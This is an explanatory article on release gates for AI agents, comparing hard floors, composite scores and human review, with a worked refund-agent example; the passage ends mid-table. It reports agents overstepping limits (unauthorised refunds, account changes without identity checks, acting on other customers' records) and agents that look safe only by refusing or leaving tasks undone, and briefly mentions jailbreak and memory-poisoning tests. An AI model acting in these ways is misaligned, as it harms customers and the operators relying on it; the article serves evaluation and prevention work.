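# Hard and soft metrics in AI agent evaluation: when a failed score should block a release and when it should go to human review

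## What a release gate decides

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools, such as databases, payment systems or browsers. Companies that run agents often change them by swapping in a newer language model, rewriting the instructions or connecting another tool. Each change creates a new version and can break something that worked before. So before customers use a new version, a team tests it and scores it on several metrics. The team then uses a rule, called the release gate, to decide from the scores whether to release the version, have a person review it, or block it.

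A release gate can raise a false alarm, by blocking a sound version or sending it to review needlessly, or make an unsafe promotion, by releasing a version that has become worse. These errors are not equally harmful. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate at a consulting firm, where a needless review takes up a consultant's time and releasing a worse version causes an incident in production. Blocking every version would prevent these incidents, but nothing would be released, so someone has to decide which failed scores block a release and which go to human review.

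That decision should come before the test, because a team that picks its number after seeing the result can always pick one that the result meets. GitLab's *How to design a decision-grade pilot for agentic AI* covers trial projects rather than releases, but it has teams write down the acceptance criteria, the metrics and the conditions for proceeding before anything runs. Its example is an agent that diagnoses failed software builds and must cut the effort of resolving them by at least 25%.

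### How a team tests a version

The basic unit is the case, which is one request with a known starting point and stated criteria for success. A case for a refund agent might be a customer who wants her money back for a jacket she bought 40 days ago, under a policy that allows 30. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes a case's transcript from its outcome. The transcript holds everything the agent wrote and every tool call it made, and the outcome is the state of the database once the agent has finished. The two can differ, since an agent may end a conversation by confirming a flight when the database holds no reservation.

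Agents can also behave differently each time they attempt the same case, so teams run each case several times. The score then depends on how they count the repeats. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. Anthropic considers this stricter measure especially important for agents that serve customers, who expect them to work every time.

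Code, a language model or a person can score an agent's output. Code checks cost little to run and are reproducible, but they can reject a valid answer that arrives in an unexpected form. A language model used this way is called an LLM judge, and it usually scores against written criteria. It can handle free text and assess qualities such as the clarity of an explanation, but its scores can vary between runs and must be checked against human judgement. Human graders are the most trusted, but they take the longest.

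Most test suites mix hard and soft metrics. Anthropic's guide includes an example in which an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100, and left the ticket resolved. An LLM judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and relied on the policy it had looked up. NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques* also suggests explicit budgets for tool calls and for the amount of text the model processes, because two agents can give the same answer, one after three precise tool calls and the other after dozens of irrelevant ones.

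A simpler refund agent, with invented figures, shows how a gate works. The team tests the agent on 200 cases, with one attempt at each to keep the arithmetic simple. The policy allows a refund in some cases and not in others, because a test made up only of customers owed a refund would never catch an agent that refunds everyone.

| Metric | What does the scoring | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
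| Tasks completed | Code, from the final state of the order records | 168 of 200 (84%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Cases free of unauthorised refunds | Code, from the payment log and the refund policy | 200 of 200 (100%) | 194 of 200 (97%) |
| Answers that pass for quality | LLM judge, from the transcript | 176 of 200 (88%) | 172 of 200 (86%) |

The new version completes 22 more tasks than the old one, but its answers are slightly worse. In six cases it also pays out money without authority, which the old version never did.

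### Hard metrics and soft metrics

A team needs thresholds to turn these scores into a decision. A threshold is the value of a metric at which the gate's decision changes, and a result on the wrong side of it is a breach. The simplest gates have one threshold and two outcomes. Letta, which makes a tool for testing agents, documents a gate that compares an average score with 0.8 and returns a code to the deployment software, 0 to continue or 1 to stop. The tool also offers a gate based on a weighted average, which is a composite score, meaning one number that combines several metrics.

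Most teams will want a release gate that can do more than approve or block a release. A hard metric is one that blocks the release if its threshold is breached, whatever the other scores are. That threshold is called a floor, and it is stated as the worst acceptable result. When a soft metric is breached, the release goes to a person, who may approve it. A waiver is a named person's recorded decision to release a version despite a breach.

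Many metrics need not be either hard or soft. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety and security, separates mandatory gates from diagnostic metrics, which engineers use for debugging. The survey's template first sets hard caps on catastrophic events and violations of fixed rules, then sets minimum levels of audit evidence, and only then optimises task success, speed and cost within those limits. In the refund example, the obvious candidate for a hard metric is the one that measures unauthorised payments.

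Hard and soft metrics differ in what happens after a breach. Breaching a hard metric blocks the release, while breaching a soft one sends it to human review. The word "hard" suggests exact measurement, so people tend to assume that code can check hard metrics and that soft metrics need a judge. But a team may let a person approve a slow version even though code can time its responses to the millisecond, and a hospital may well want a fabricated medical fact to block the release even if only a judge can detect it.

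Researchers disagree about whether a model judge's score should ever block a release by itself. Under *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026), a proposed open standard for recording evaluation results, a finding that rests only on a model's judgement can send a release to review but never block it. Zeloni and colleagues allow such a finding to block a release once the team has validated the judge against human labels for that particular deployment.

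A hard metric is only as reliable as the check used to measure it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations, 120 of which were labelled by two people. In 11 of those 120, the agent changed a database record when policy forbade it, for example by cancelling a booking. A few lines of code caught all 11 by comparing whether the case called for a change with whether one occurred. The main LLM judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what information it was given. The code check was possible because the benchmark states in advance whether each case calls for a change. A live service has no such answer key, but a release test does, because the team writes the cases. If a team forbids such changes but relies on a similar LLM judge to detect them, its release gate won't reliably block them.

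Hard metrics are also often confused with absolute thresholds. An absolute threshold is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the previous release's score. For example, *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a chat agent in commercial use whose gates include a task success rate above 80% and a safety pass rate of at least 95%. A relative threshold is measured from the baseline, which is the approved version with its recorded scores. It sets a tolerated regression, or margin, which is the largest drop below the baseline that doesn't count as a breach. Either kind of threshold can be hard or soft, and can apply to all the cases or to a slice, a subset such as one task type or one customer group.

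The choice between an absolute threshold and a comparison with the baseline can reverse a result. The refund agent's quality score fell from 88% to 86%, which comfortably passes an absolute threshold of 80% but fails a baseline comparison with a margin of one percentage point. Maiorano's 80% threshold shows the weakness of a fixed number. Its designers set it 12 to 15 points below the agent's usual performance of 92 to 95%, so a version could drop from 94% to 81% and still pass.

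A gate can also compare a candidate with the baseline case by case. *AgentDevel* (2026), which treats improving agents as release engineering, centres its gate on flips, the cases whose result changes between the current version and the candidate. The refund agent passes four fewer cases for quality. That could mean that four cases newly fail and none newly pass, or that 30 newly fail and 26 newly pass, and a reviewer would want to know which.

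Some papers define hard and soft metrics differently. *SkillGLoW* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves over long series of tasks, uses "hard" for all-or-nothing success and "soft" for partial credit. Its gate uses the soft metric to decide whether to keep a change.

### The AGO decision rule

Zeloni and colleagues built AGO for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, such as a company assistant that looks up the staff handbook before replying. Their clients' test sets have only tens to a few hundred cases, and the consultants must be able to defend every automated decision they sign. AGO's rule is therefore short enough to write out in full.

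The team first gives each metric one of three modes. An *observe* metric appears in the report but doesn't affect the decision. Failing a *review* (soft) metric requires human review, and failing a *block* (hard) metric stops the release. AGO also has a fixed list of critical findings that block the release in any mode. The list includes leaked personal data or passwords, signs of prompt injection (text planted to hijack the model), forbidden phrases, missing source documents and output in the wrong format. A personal-data leak therefore blocks the release even if someone sets that check to *observe* by mistake.

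For each case, the gate takes the first of these steps that applies:

1. If no metric returned a result, the case is *not evaluable*.
2. If the case failed a block metric or produced a critical finding, the outcome is *block*.
3. If the case failed any other metric that is not on observe, the outcome is *manual review*.
4. Otherwise the outcome is *promote*.

The gate then combines the case results, generally taking the strictest. One blocked case blocks the whole version. If no case is evaluable, neither is the version. Otherwise, the version goes to manual review if any case needs review or if only some cases are evaluable. The gate promotes the version only if every case comes out as promote. AGO also compares the new version statistically with the old one, but that comparison cannot override a block.

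AGO never counts missing evidence as a pass. If the judge returns garbled output instead of a score, AGO marks the metric as failed, with an explanation, and sends the case to a person. Recording a zero would make the error look like a genuine score of zero, and dropping the case from the average would hide it. This protection depends on the checks as well as the four steps, so anyone who adopts the steps also needs checks that report their own failures. Step 1 catches only cases with no results at all. If a judge crashed without leaving a result and the code checks passed, the steps alone would promote the case. Zeloni and colleagues prevent this by having each safety rule emit a result even when it times out and by treating a judge's error as a failure.

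Little in the rule depends on document retrieval apart from a few entries in the critical list. The modes work for any metric that gives a pass or fail on each case, including a check on what an agent did with a payment system. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, applies much the same logic directly to agents, so that misuse of a tool or missing evidence of mandatory compliance prevents release however good the overall score. However, Zeloni and colleagues did not test AGO on agents, so the case for using it on them rests on logic rather than results. AGO also takes only one answer per case, so a team that runs each case five times must decide whether one bad run fails the case, as it surely should for unauthorised payments.

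### The refund agent under the rule

Unauthorised refunds are not on AGO's critical list, which its designers wrote with documents in mind, so the refund team has to set that metric to block a release. In this example, the team does so and sends failed scores for task completion and answer quality to human review.

Step 2 marks the six cases with unauthorised refunds as "block", and one would have been enough to block the version. The 22 extra completed tasks cannot offset them, and neither could a perfect score on everything else. The new version's other failures, 10 incomplete tasks and 28 poor answers, could at most have sent it to manual review.

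Under the same rule, the old version also goes to manual review, because it left 32 tasks incomplete and gave 24 poor answers. Neither version qualifies for automatic promotion, which requires passing all 200 cases on every metric not set to observe. Such a strict rule suits a consulting firm whose staff expect to read every case that falls short. A company that ships weekly and accepts 85% on quality would have to loosen the rule, probably by applying the threshold to the overall rate instead of to each case.

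Without the six unauthorised refunds, the gate would return manual review for the new version, as it does for the old one. It would also return manual review if the refunds remained but the team had left that metric on review. The six refunds would then reach a reviewer among 44 failed checks.

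## The case for floors that no other score can offset

The refund team made unauthorised refunds a hard metric, so its gate blocked the new version. A team that relied on one overall score would have released it, because the plain average of the three metrics rose from 90.7% for the old version to 92.7% for the new one. That average depends only on how many of the 600 checks failed (three for each of 200 cases), which was 56 for the old version and 44 for the new one. Six of those 44 failures were payments the company never authorised, and the average gives each of them the same weight as a badly worded answer.

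Supporters of floors think a gate should never allow that exchange. Salesforce's *Why Technical Accuracy is the Wrong Metric for Agent Success* sorts the company's agent failures into tiers that guide release decisions. The most serious tier, P0, covers failures that break trust, such as a legal agent confidently giving an outdated answer about contract terms. The rule is that "P0 blocks deployment," and a good record on the lower tiers doesn't offset a P0 failure. If the agent is already live, Salesforce pulls it. P1 failures, in which the agent misunderstands what the user wants, stop the company from extending a pilot to more people. P2 failures are accurate answers in an awkward form, which may lead users to quietly stop using the agent.

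Lonkar (2026) takes the same position in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a purely theoretical paper, with no experiments, on software that reads invoices and bank statements. Developers often score such software by the share of characters it gets wrong, which treats a misread letter in a paragraph much like a misread digit in an amount. Lonkar argues that a system "should not pass solely because its weighted average is high". The template in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* similarly caps catastrophic events before it optimises usefulness.

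### How an average hides a breach

Choosing better weights does not solve the problem, as Lonkar proves. Take any weighted average of two or more metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with positive weights that add up to 1. Call one of the metrics critical and let its weight be w. There are always two possible versions, A and B, such that A has the higher average although it is worse on the critical metric. The proof constructs them:

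1. Give version A a score of 0 on the critical metric and 1 on all the others. Its average is 1 − w.
2. Give version B the same score, b, on every metric, and choose b above 0 but below 1 − w. Its average is b.
3. Because b is less than 1 − w, A ranks above B. Yet A scored 0 on the critical metric and B scored b.

With three equal weights, A averages 66.7% and beats a version that scores 60% on every metric. A is an absurd agent, and the proof shows only that a reversal is possible, not that it is common. But the refund agent produces a reversal with ordinary numbers.

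A heavier weight on the critical metric raises the gains needed elsewhere to offset a worse score on it, but still allows the offset. Suppose the refund team puts weight w on unauthorised refunds and splits the rest equally between completed tasks and answer quality. The new version stays ahead until w passes 60%. If it had also completed every task and written only good answers, it would have stayed ahead until w passed 82%.

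Lonkar still sees a use for composite scores, which is to rank the versions that have already met every floor.

### When an average does enforce a floor

A gate may compare the average with a fixed cut-off instead of with another version's average, and a high enough cut-off does enforce a floor. Let the safety metric have weight w and floor f, and suppose the gate releases any version whose average is at least c. The hardest version for this gate to catch falls just short of the floor on safety and is perfect on everything else. Its average is just under (1 − w) + wf. So the gate blocks every version below the floor only if

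(1 − w) + wf ≤ c.

Suppose three metrics have equal weight and one has a floor of 99%. A version that just meets the floor and scores 100% on the other two averages 0.667 + 0.330, so a cut-off on the average must be about 99.7% to enforce the floor. On 200 cases, the floor allows two unauthorised refunds, while the cut-off allows two failed checks of any kind out of 600. The cut-off would therefore block a version that made no unauthorised refunds but wrote three poor answers.

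The condition can also be written as 1 − c ≤ w(1 − f), which means that the allowed overall shortfall can be no larger than the allowed safety shortfall multiplied by the safety metric's weight. Since that weight is less than 1, the cut-off must be higher than the safety floor, unless the floor is 100%, in which case the cut-off must also be 100%. For example, a team with an overall cut-off of 90% cannot enforce a 99% safety floor with any set of weights.

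The team can avoid this by converting the safety metric to pass or fail before averaging, with 1 for a version that meets the floor and 0 for one that doesn't. A version below the floor then averages at most 1 − w, where w is the safety metric's weight, so with three equal weights any cut-off above 66.7% blocks it. But the conversion already applies a floor, so the team could block the version at that point without computing an average.

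### Four ways to combine a floor with a score

Lonkar's rule sets a separate maximum for each critical error rate and a minimum for the average. It assigns 1 to each condition met and 0 to each condition missed, then multiplies these values, so a single 0 makes the result 0. If the maximum for unauthorised refunds is 1%, the new version fails with its 3% rate, whatever its other scores. Lonkar recommends comparing the maximum with an upper confidence bound on the error rate, so a version with no observed errors can still fail if the test was too small.

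*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has LLM judges score each conversation against them from 0 to 100. AgentPex averages the scores, weighting each 3, 2 or 1 by importance, and caps the result at the lowest critical score.

With a cut-off of c, this formula blocks any version that has a critical score below c, however well it does elsewhere. This creates a floor, but the floor equals the cut-off and is the same for every critical metric. A refund team with a cut-off of 90% would tolerate up to 20 unauthorised refunds in 200 cases. To tolerate no more than two, it would have to raise the cut-off to 99%, which would also require a 99% average. The new version's safety score of 97% is higher than its average, so the bound doesn't change its overall score of 92.7%.

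Sharma and colleagues apply the formula to one conversation at a time, where a single unauthorised refund might lower the score a lot. Averaging over many conversations lets high scores in some offset such failures in others. They scored 424 simulated customer-service conversations by three older models. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest mean at 62.9, followed by GPT-4.1 at 62.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 57.6. But o4-mini was also the only one that changed customers' accounts without the required identity check, which it did seven times in its 140 conversations. The averages alone don't reveal this problem, and Sharma and colleagues advise against choosing o4-mini where authentication is critical.

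*AgentAudit*, by Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), combines ten weighted scores into a total out of 100. It caps that total at 30 if the score for security, faithfulness to what the tools returned, or consistency with the expected way of carrying out the task is 29.9 or lower. The cap prevents nine good scores from hiding a very low score in one of those three areas, but it has no effect when all three are above 29.9. Security has 8% of the weight, so an agent that scores 100 on everything else gets a total of 30 if its security score is 29.9, but 94.4 if its security score is 30.

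The security score is also an average across six kinds of attack. An agent could fall for every jailbreak (a prompt that gets the model to break its rules), every attempt to poison its memory, and two of the other four kinds of attack, and still score 30 for security. It would probably lose points on other metrics too, but the cap wouldn't apply.

A cap on the total score can send a case to human review instead of failing it. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstration in which an "anaesthetist" agent summarises the risks to a patient before surgery, and an LLM judge compares that summary with ones written by specialist agents. If the anaesthetist agent leaves out a critical item that the patient's record supports, the judge caps the total at 69 out of 100 and flags the case for human review. The cap is needed because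 critical items make up only 30% of the score, and a summary with one major omission can still earn up to 40% of that part. Without the cap, it could score almost 82, which counts as medium agreement.

HarnessAudit (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent together with its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and permissions. It combines task completion, the validity of the agent's actions and how well the agent copes with disruptions into one score, then multiplies that by a safety score between 0 and 1. A safety score of 0 therefore makes the final score 0, and the final score can never be higher than the safety score.

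But the safety score is the plain mean of three others, for using tools, accessing records and sharing information. An agent that scores 0 for sharing information and 1 for the other two keeps two thirds of its marks. One call to a forbidden tool takes 0.30 off one of the three scores, which removes a tenth of the agent's marks for that task. Even if safety were a single number, multiplying it by usefulness would let a large enough gain in usefulness make up for any fall in safety that stops short of 0.

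Both effects appear in the results of Liu and colleagues. On the OpenClaw agent harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on task completion (0.74 against 0.56) but lower on safety (0.34 against 0.77), and the multiplication put Gemini well ahead overall (0.41 against 0.21). However, ChatGPT-5.4 beat Kimi K2.6 overall by 0.32 to 0.30 because it completed more of its tasks, even though it was less safe on all three measures.

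The refund agent's results under each rule are below. In these results, unauthorised refunds are the only critical metric, all averages use equal weights, and the error rates are the observed ones.

| Rule | Old version | New version | When other scores can offset unauthorised refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.7% | 92.7% | Always |
| Separate conditions: at most 1% unauthorised refunds, average at least 90% | Released | Blocked | Only while the rate stays within 1% |
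| Average bounded by the lowest critical score | 90.7% | 92.7% | While the safety score is at or above the cut-off |
| Total capped at 30 | 90.7% | 92.7% | While the safety score is above 29.9% |
| Safety score as a multiplier | 86.0% | 87.8% | While the safety score is above 0 |

Only the separate conditions block the new version. The other formulas all rank it above the old one. AgentPex, AgentAudit and HarnessAudit are designed largely to diagnose and compare agents, and all three also report the component scores. A team that uses one of these formulas for a release gate should set its floors on those component scores and use the total only for ranking.

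### Which metrics deserve a floor

A team should be selective about its hard metrics. One good reason to give a metric a floor is that nobody can undo the harm it measures. Clegg and colleagues give the example of bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave a patient's lungs sensitive to oxygen for life. The high oxygen levels routine in general anaesthesia can then cause severe lung damage, which was often fatal in the reported cases. A risk summary that leaves out bleomycin is therefore a different kind of failure from one that lists the right risks in a poor order. When the refund agent leaves a task incomplete, it is a nuisance, but staff can finish the task.

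Another good reason for a floor is that the agent did something it had no permission or legal right to do. This can justify a floor even when the damage is repairable. If an agent opens a customer's private records by mistake, she never agreed to bear that risk so that other customers could get faster answers, and the company has no right to make that trade for her.

However, a team has to define permissions in enough detail to cover records as well as tools. Liu and colleagues found that agents seldom choose an obviously inappropriate tool and more often apply a plausible one to the wrong record, such as another customer's order. A floor that counts only calls to forbidden tools would miss those cases.

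Not every broken instruction is a breach of permission. Sharma and colleagues counted 723 violations in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's conversations, and in 449 of them the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. The instructions prohibited this and it is easy to detect, but it doesn't necessarily affect the customer's booking. Skipping an identity check is also easy to define and is far more serious. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers mark which instructions are mandatory and which are advice. Only the mandatory ones are candidates for a floor.

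Every floor needs a definition that different people would apply in the same way. Otherwise, people who disagree about releasing a version will end up arguing about whether it breached the floor. Clegg and colleagues found that the instructions for their own judge required it to "penalise" inaccuracies without specifying by how much, and to check that statements were "factually supported" without defining support.

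Salesforce's tiers have a similar weakness. Its release rule puts safety violations in P0, but its list of checks puts staying "within safe and appropriate limits" under P1. The same failure could therefore stop the agent altogether or only stop its expansion. P0 also covers any factual error, and an agent that answers thousands of questions will eventually make one. P0 would be easier to apply if Salesforce listed the facts that matter, such as prices, contract terms or doses, and set a maximum error rate for each.

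To justify a floor that no other score can offset, a failure must be clearly defined and must either cause irreversible harm, exceed the agent's permissions or break the law. Unauthorised refunds qualify, unlike answer quality, because a written policy defines them and the agent has no authority to make them.

The right choice also depends on what people use the output for. Lonkar grades errors from C0 (cosmetic) to C4 (critical to safety, compliance or the law). A wrong date is C2 if it only affects a search index, but it can be C4 if it determines a filing deadline. So a team can't copy its list of floors from another company's agent.

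### Whether a floor gives one harm unlimited weight

The main philosophical objection to floors comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. In this theory, a decision-maker assigns each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. A large enough benefit can therefore outweigh any harm with a finite value.

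Suppose a completed task is worth $10 to the company and an unauthorised refund costs it $30. The new version gains $220 from 22 more completed tasks and loses $180 on six unauthorised refunds. Leaving aside its four extra poor answers, it comes out $40 ahead, but the floor blocks it, and would do so even if the gain were a million dollars. Such a rule seems justified only if each unauthorised refund has an infinite cost, and nobody thinks a $30 refund is infinitely bad. A company that did couldn't run a refund agent at all, because every agent has some chance of paying out wrongly.

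That argument works against a rule that forbids any chance of harm, but a floor on a rate only limits how often the harm may happen. Lonkar uses such limits in a method for deciding which documents a machine may process by itself. The method minimises expected loss, including the cost of human review, while keeping each critical error rate below its maximum and the workload within what reviewers can handle. Within those limits, it trades errors off against costs, as expected utility theory recommends. A 99% floor for the refund agent allows two unauthorised refunds in 200 cases, so it does not give those refunds infinite weight.

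The team can also work out what a stricter floor sacrifices. If the refund team must choose between the two versions, a floor of 99% instead of 97% means 22 fewer completed tasks and six fewer unauthorised refunds. The team is then treating one such refund as at least as bad as 3.7 incomplete tasks, and anyone who finds that excessive can argue for a floor of 97%. Floors are much clearer to argue about than weights, because a finance manager can say how many wrong payments in a thousand are acceptable but will struggle to say whether security deserves 8% of a total. Nag and colleagues describe AgentAudit's weights as defaults that still need calibration.

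The team usually fixes a blocked version and submits it again, so the objection is also wrong to assume that blocking a version permanently loses its benefits. If the fix stops the unauthorised refunds without undoing the improvement, the team goes without those 22 extra tasks per 200 cases for only a few days or weeks.

The objection is still partly right. Under a 99% floor, a release with two unauthorised refunds passes and one with three is blocked, although the third refund is no worse than the second. Under a 100% floor, a single breach in the test blocks the release, however large its benefits. A team should set a floor that strict only for harms it would refuse to accept in exchange for a better product.

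Estimating the cost of each harm might well be better than setting floors if companies had reliable figures for all of them. Most companies can only guess at the cost of a leaked medical record or an account changed without an identity check, and if that guess is ten times too low, almost any agent would pass on its average score. Lonkar recommends stating losses in money only where there is evidence for the amounts, and otherwise reporting how severe the errors are and how often they occur.

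### What many floors cost

Each extra floor is another chance to block a sound version. If a sound version has a 2% chance of failing any one floor through bad luck, five independent floors will block about 10% of sound versions and twenty will block about 33%. Sharma and colleagues point out that one mistake can break several related rules, so in practice the failures overlap and the real figures would be lower. Lonkar also notes that a separate 95% confidence bound for each floor doesn't give 95% confidence in all of them together. The team has to make each bound stricter as it adds floors, which takes more test cases.

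In Sharma and colleagues' results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect outcome score in 58 conversations but broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them. If every instruction were a floor, only the other ten would have passed. By contrast, Clegg and colleagues kept their lists of critical items very short, with just two for the kidney specialist, and reported that this made the specialist agents' summaries much more consistent.

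Floors can also favour agents that refuse too much. A refund agent that refused every request would pass any floor on unauthorised refunds. AgentAudit has a category, "Safe_by_incompetence", for agents that avoid harm only because they failed to understand the task, and Nag and colleagues warn against mistaking this for security. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* also acknowledges that safeguards against catastrophic failures can make an agent less useful.

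Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness and found that those that completed more tasks tended to be less safe, and that violations rose with the number of actions taken. A gate made up only of prohibitions would therefore tend to favour agents that do less.

The obvious remedy is to set a minimum score for useful work alongside the prohibitions, measured on cases where the agent ought to act. Lonkar's rule sets a minimum average, but an average can hide poor task completion just as it hides unauthorised refunds, so completion should have its own threshold. Liu and colleagues also recalculate safety using only the runs in which the agent completed at least a given share of the task. When they raise that share from 20% to 80%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's safety score falls from 0.81 to 0.76, and Kimi K2.6's falls from 0.68 to 0.31. Much of Kimi's apparent safety seems to come from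 leaving tasks unfinished.

An agent can become safer without doing less. When Liu and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.6 from OpenClaw to Claude Code, its developer's own harness, its completion score rose from 0.74 to 0.82 and its safety score from 0.34 to 0.43. Moving ChatGPT-5.4 from OpenClaw to OpenAI's Codex also raised completion, from 0.66 to 0.76, but cut safety from 0.53 to 0.34 because the model took many more actions there. A team whose agent scores below a floor could therefore look at the tools and permissions around the model before teaching the agent to refuse more.

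## The case for sending a breach to a person

Suppose the refund team stops the unauthorised refunds and the new version's other results stay the same. Its answer quality, a soft metric, still breaches a margin of one percentage point. Blocking the version would give up 22 completed tasks in every 200 to avoid four poor answers. Someone could instead read the answers and decide whether to release the version.

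### What a failed score leaves open

The agent may have missed the threshold by chance. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report on testing agents for regressions, gives the example of an agent that must succeed at least 85% of the time and passes 45 of 50 runs. That is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the true rate could be on either side of the threshold. At the same pass rate, the team would need about 200 runs to be confident that the agent meets the threshold. Bhardwaj's gate therefore has a third verdict, "inconclusive", which sends the version to a person. He reasons that teams may prefer to accept some unclear results under supervision rather than block every release.

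More runs would also reduce the doubt, but Bhardwaj puts one complex run of a leading model at $5 to $15, so 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. A reviewer would probably cost less, but she can't get a better estimate of the true pass rate from the same 50 runs than a statistical calculation gives. She can only read the five failures and judge how much they matter. If chance is the only worry and it affects a single scenario, another 150 runs for $750 to $2,250 may be a better use of the money.

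A drop can also be real but worth accepting. At the earlier value of $10 per completed task, the 22 extra tasks outweigh the four extra poor answers unless each poor answer costs more than $55. A team could write this trade-off into the gate if it foresaw it, but it won't foresee every such trade-off.

Finally, a score doesn't show why it fell. In *AI Agent Evaluation*, Peltinovich, Segner and colleagues (2025) describe how Monte Carlo, which sells data-monitoring software, tests its own agent. They trace failures to rewritten prompts, changed tools, new model versions and missing context. In their experience, about one test in ten is itself wrong, giving a bad result even though the agent's output is fine. Changing the judge can also move scores. Fetch Rewards' *Eval Gate Operations*, an undated guide for the company's engineers, requires anyone who substantially rewrites a judge's criteria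 to reset the thresholds or schedule that work.

Four fewer of the refund agent's answers might have passed because its replies became shorter and the judge scores longer replies higher. Or the agent might have started inventing delivery dates. The score would drop from 88% to 86% in either case, but only the invented dates would be a good reason to hold the version back.

### When review is the cheapest choice

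Review takes up staff time and reviewers make mistakes, so not every unclear result deserves one. A team can work out which do by comparing expected costs. The comparison needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that the version is bad, given its test results
- H, the harm if a bad version ships
- D, the cost of blocking a good version, which is mostly delay
- R, the cost of a review
- m, the share of bad versions that reviewers miss

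The expected loss is pH from releasing the version, (1 − p)D from blocking it, and R + mpH from sending it to review. Review always adds R, and the harm H still occurs if the version is bad and the reviewer misses it.

Review is cheaper than releasing when R + mpH is less than pH, which means

p > R / ((1 − m)H).

It is cheaper than blocking when R + mpH is less than (1 − p)D, which means

p < (D − R) / (mH + D).

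Suppose a bad version does $1,000,000 of harm, blocking a good one costs $20,000, a review costs $5,000 and reviewers miss 20% of bad versions. The lower limit is then 5,000/800,000, or about 0.6%, and the upper limit is 15,000/220,000, or about 6.8%. The team should release a version if the probability that it is bad is below 0.6%, block it if the probability is above 6.8%, and otherwise send it to review.

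This also explains why a noisy score should usually lead to review. Suppose one version in 100 is bad, and a metric fails 60% of bad versions. If it also fails 20% of good versions, a breach raises the chance that the version is bad from 1% to only 2.9%, so a person should review it. If it fails only 1% of good versions, a breach raises that chance to 38%, and the team should block the release.

The limits move a lot when the assumptions change.

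| Change to the example | Review is cheapest when p is between |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% and 6.8% |
| A bad version does $10,000,000 of harm | 0.06% and 0.7% |
| Reviewers miss half of bad versions | 1.0% and 2.9% |
| Reviewers miss three quarters of bad versions | Never |
| Reviewers also reject 10% of good versions | 0.9% and 6.0% |
| A review costs $15,000 | 1.9% and 2.3% |

When the harm is ten times larger, blocking has the lowest expected loss once the probability exceeds about 0.7%, so even the noisy metric's breach, at 2.9%, should block the release. Comparing expected losses can therefore justify a hard metric without treating any harm as infinitely bad.

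The case for a hard metric depends on how often reviewers miss a bad version, as well as on the harm it would do. If reviewers caught every bad version, the upper limit would be 75% however large the harm, and the team would rarely have a reason to block a release without asking someone. The 20% miss rate used here is an assumption that a team would have to check against its own reviewers.

### From character recognition to releases

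The idea comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. According to VisionBib, a bibliography of computer vision, *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) introduced rejection, which lets a machine decline to classify a character. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then set out the best rule for when to decline. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces a branch of machine learning to this work and notes that a human expert can take over the rejected cases.

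*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two classes. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the classifier should choose a class only when that class's probability is above 1 − c, which is 80% when c is 0.2. The release model gives exactly this rule if H and D are both 1, R is c and reviewers never miss anything. Unlike Chow's rule, the release model assigns different losses to shipping a bad version and blocking a good one, and it allows for reviewers being wrong.

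Both models require known probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that people usually don't know them in real problems, and cites research in which Chow's rule did badly when the estimates were far off. Release teams have especially little data for estimating these probabilities, because a team that ships a few dozen versions a year sees very few bad ones. However, the estimate only has to be on the correct side of each limit. In the example, the team should block the release whether p is 20% or 40%.

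A team may also be unable to assign a cost to a review. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two methods that don't require one. Applied to a release gate, the team could set the largest acceptable share of bad versions among those released automatically, then review as few versions as possible. Or it could set the number of versions reviewers can handle, then minimise the bad ones among the rest. The paper proves that both methods lead to the same kind of strategy as assigning costs does.

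Doctors use a similar model when they choose between treating a patient, ordering a test and doing nothing. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed attempts to estimate how likely tuberculosis must be before treatment is justified. Calculations based on expected harms generally put the threshold at 2% to 3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation the review offers is that doctors count a death caused by unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease. Another is that the calculations leave out relevant factors such as pressure on scarce resources.

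Release thresholds set by instinct could be just as far from a team's own cost estimates, which the team can check by calculating the costs its thresholds imply. By default, Zeloni and colleagues' AGO gate sends a version to review when the risk of a regression reaches 50% and blocks it at 80%. If a review costs $5,000 and misses 20% of bad versions, those thresholds are right when a bad release costs $12,500 and blocking a good one costs $35,000. They would be far too lenient for a payment agent, but AGO counts any fall of more than three percentage points in the pass rate as a regression, and such a fall may do only modest harm.

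Zeloni and colleagues also simulated a stricter setting that starts review at 40%. In tests of 200 cases, they compared versions whose true pass rate had fallen by five points with versions that had not changed.

| Gate's decision | Worse versions | Unchanged versions |
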